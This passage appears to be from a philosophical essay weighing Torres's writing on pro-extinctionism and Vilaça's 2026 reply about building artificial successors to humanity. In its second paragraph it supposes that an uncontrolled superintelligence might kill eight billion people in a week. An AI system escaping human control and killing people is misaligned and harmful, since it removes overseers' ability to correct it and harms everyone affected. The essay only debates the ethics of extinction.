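In the 2025 paper, Torres writes of being "not a pro-extinctionist" but having some sympathy for three arguments for pro-extinctionism, namely that existence is inherently bad, that the world as it is contains an appalling amount of suffering, and that humans are destroying the rest of nature. Opponents could easily misrepresent Torres as wanting humanity to end. Torres remains mainly an equivalence theorist, with some sympathy for further-loss views, including humanism.

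This is hard to reconcile with the dilemma in Truthdig, where Torres says that our species dies out whether or not anyone controls the superintelligence, and that "the outcome is the same either way". On an equivalence view, the two outcomes could be very different. An uncontrolled superintelligence might kill eight billion people in a week. Under a controlled one, people might choose enhancement or childlessness over several centuries, and an equivalence theorist would not object to that. Torres could reply that the change wouldn't really be voluntary, which is a reasonable fear, or appeal to humanism and say that the loss of *Homo sapiens* is bad however it happens. Either reply would repair the dilemma, but Torres would have to argue for it.

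Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticises Torres's 2025 paper in the same journal. He objects that Torres calls the existing work on the subject inadequate without properly reviewing it, and uses two of Bostrom's texts to represent transhumanists. As evidence of more work, he cites two Google Scholar searches that found 259 and 174 results. These counts don't show that any of the results answers Torres's question, but it was up to Torres to show that none does. Vilaça also objects to treating seven movements as one because of what some of their members believe, and to Torres's habit of labelling opponents eugenicists.

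Murilo Vilaça has a personal stake, because Torres's paper criticises an article he wrote with Andrea Lavazza in 2024. They argued that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, it would be better to consider making artificial successors, which could preserve some of what is valuable about human beings, than to do nothing. In a footnote, Torres objects to the sort of "digital eugenics" that their article explores. Vilaça answers that he and Lavazza advocate neither the extinction of humanity nor its replacement by superior machines. He is right, because in their scenario everyone is about to die whatever anybody does, so building successors would neither cause those deaths nor require anyone to find them acceptable.
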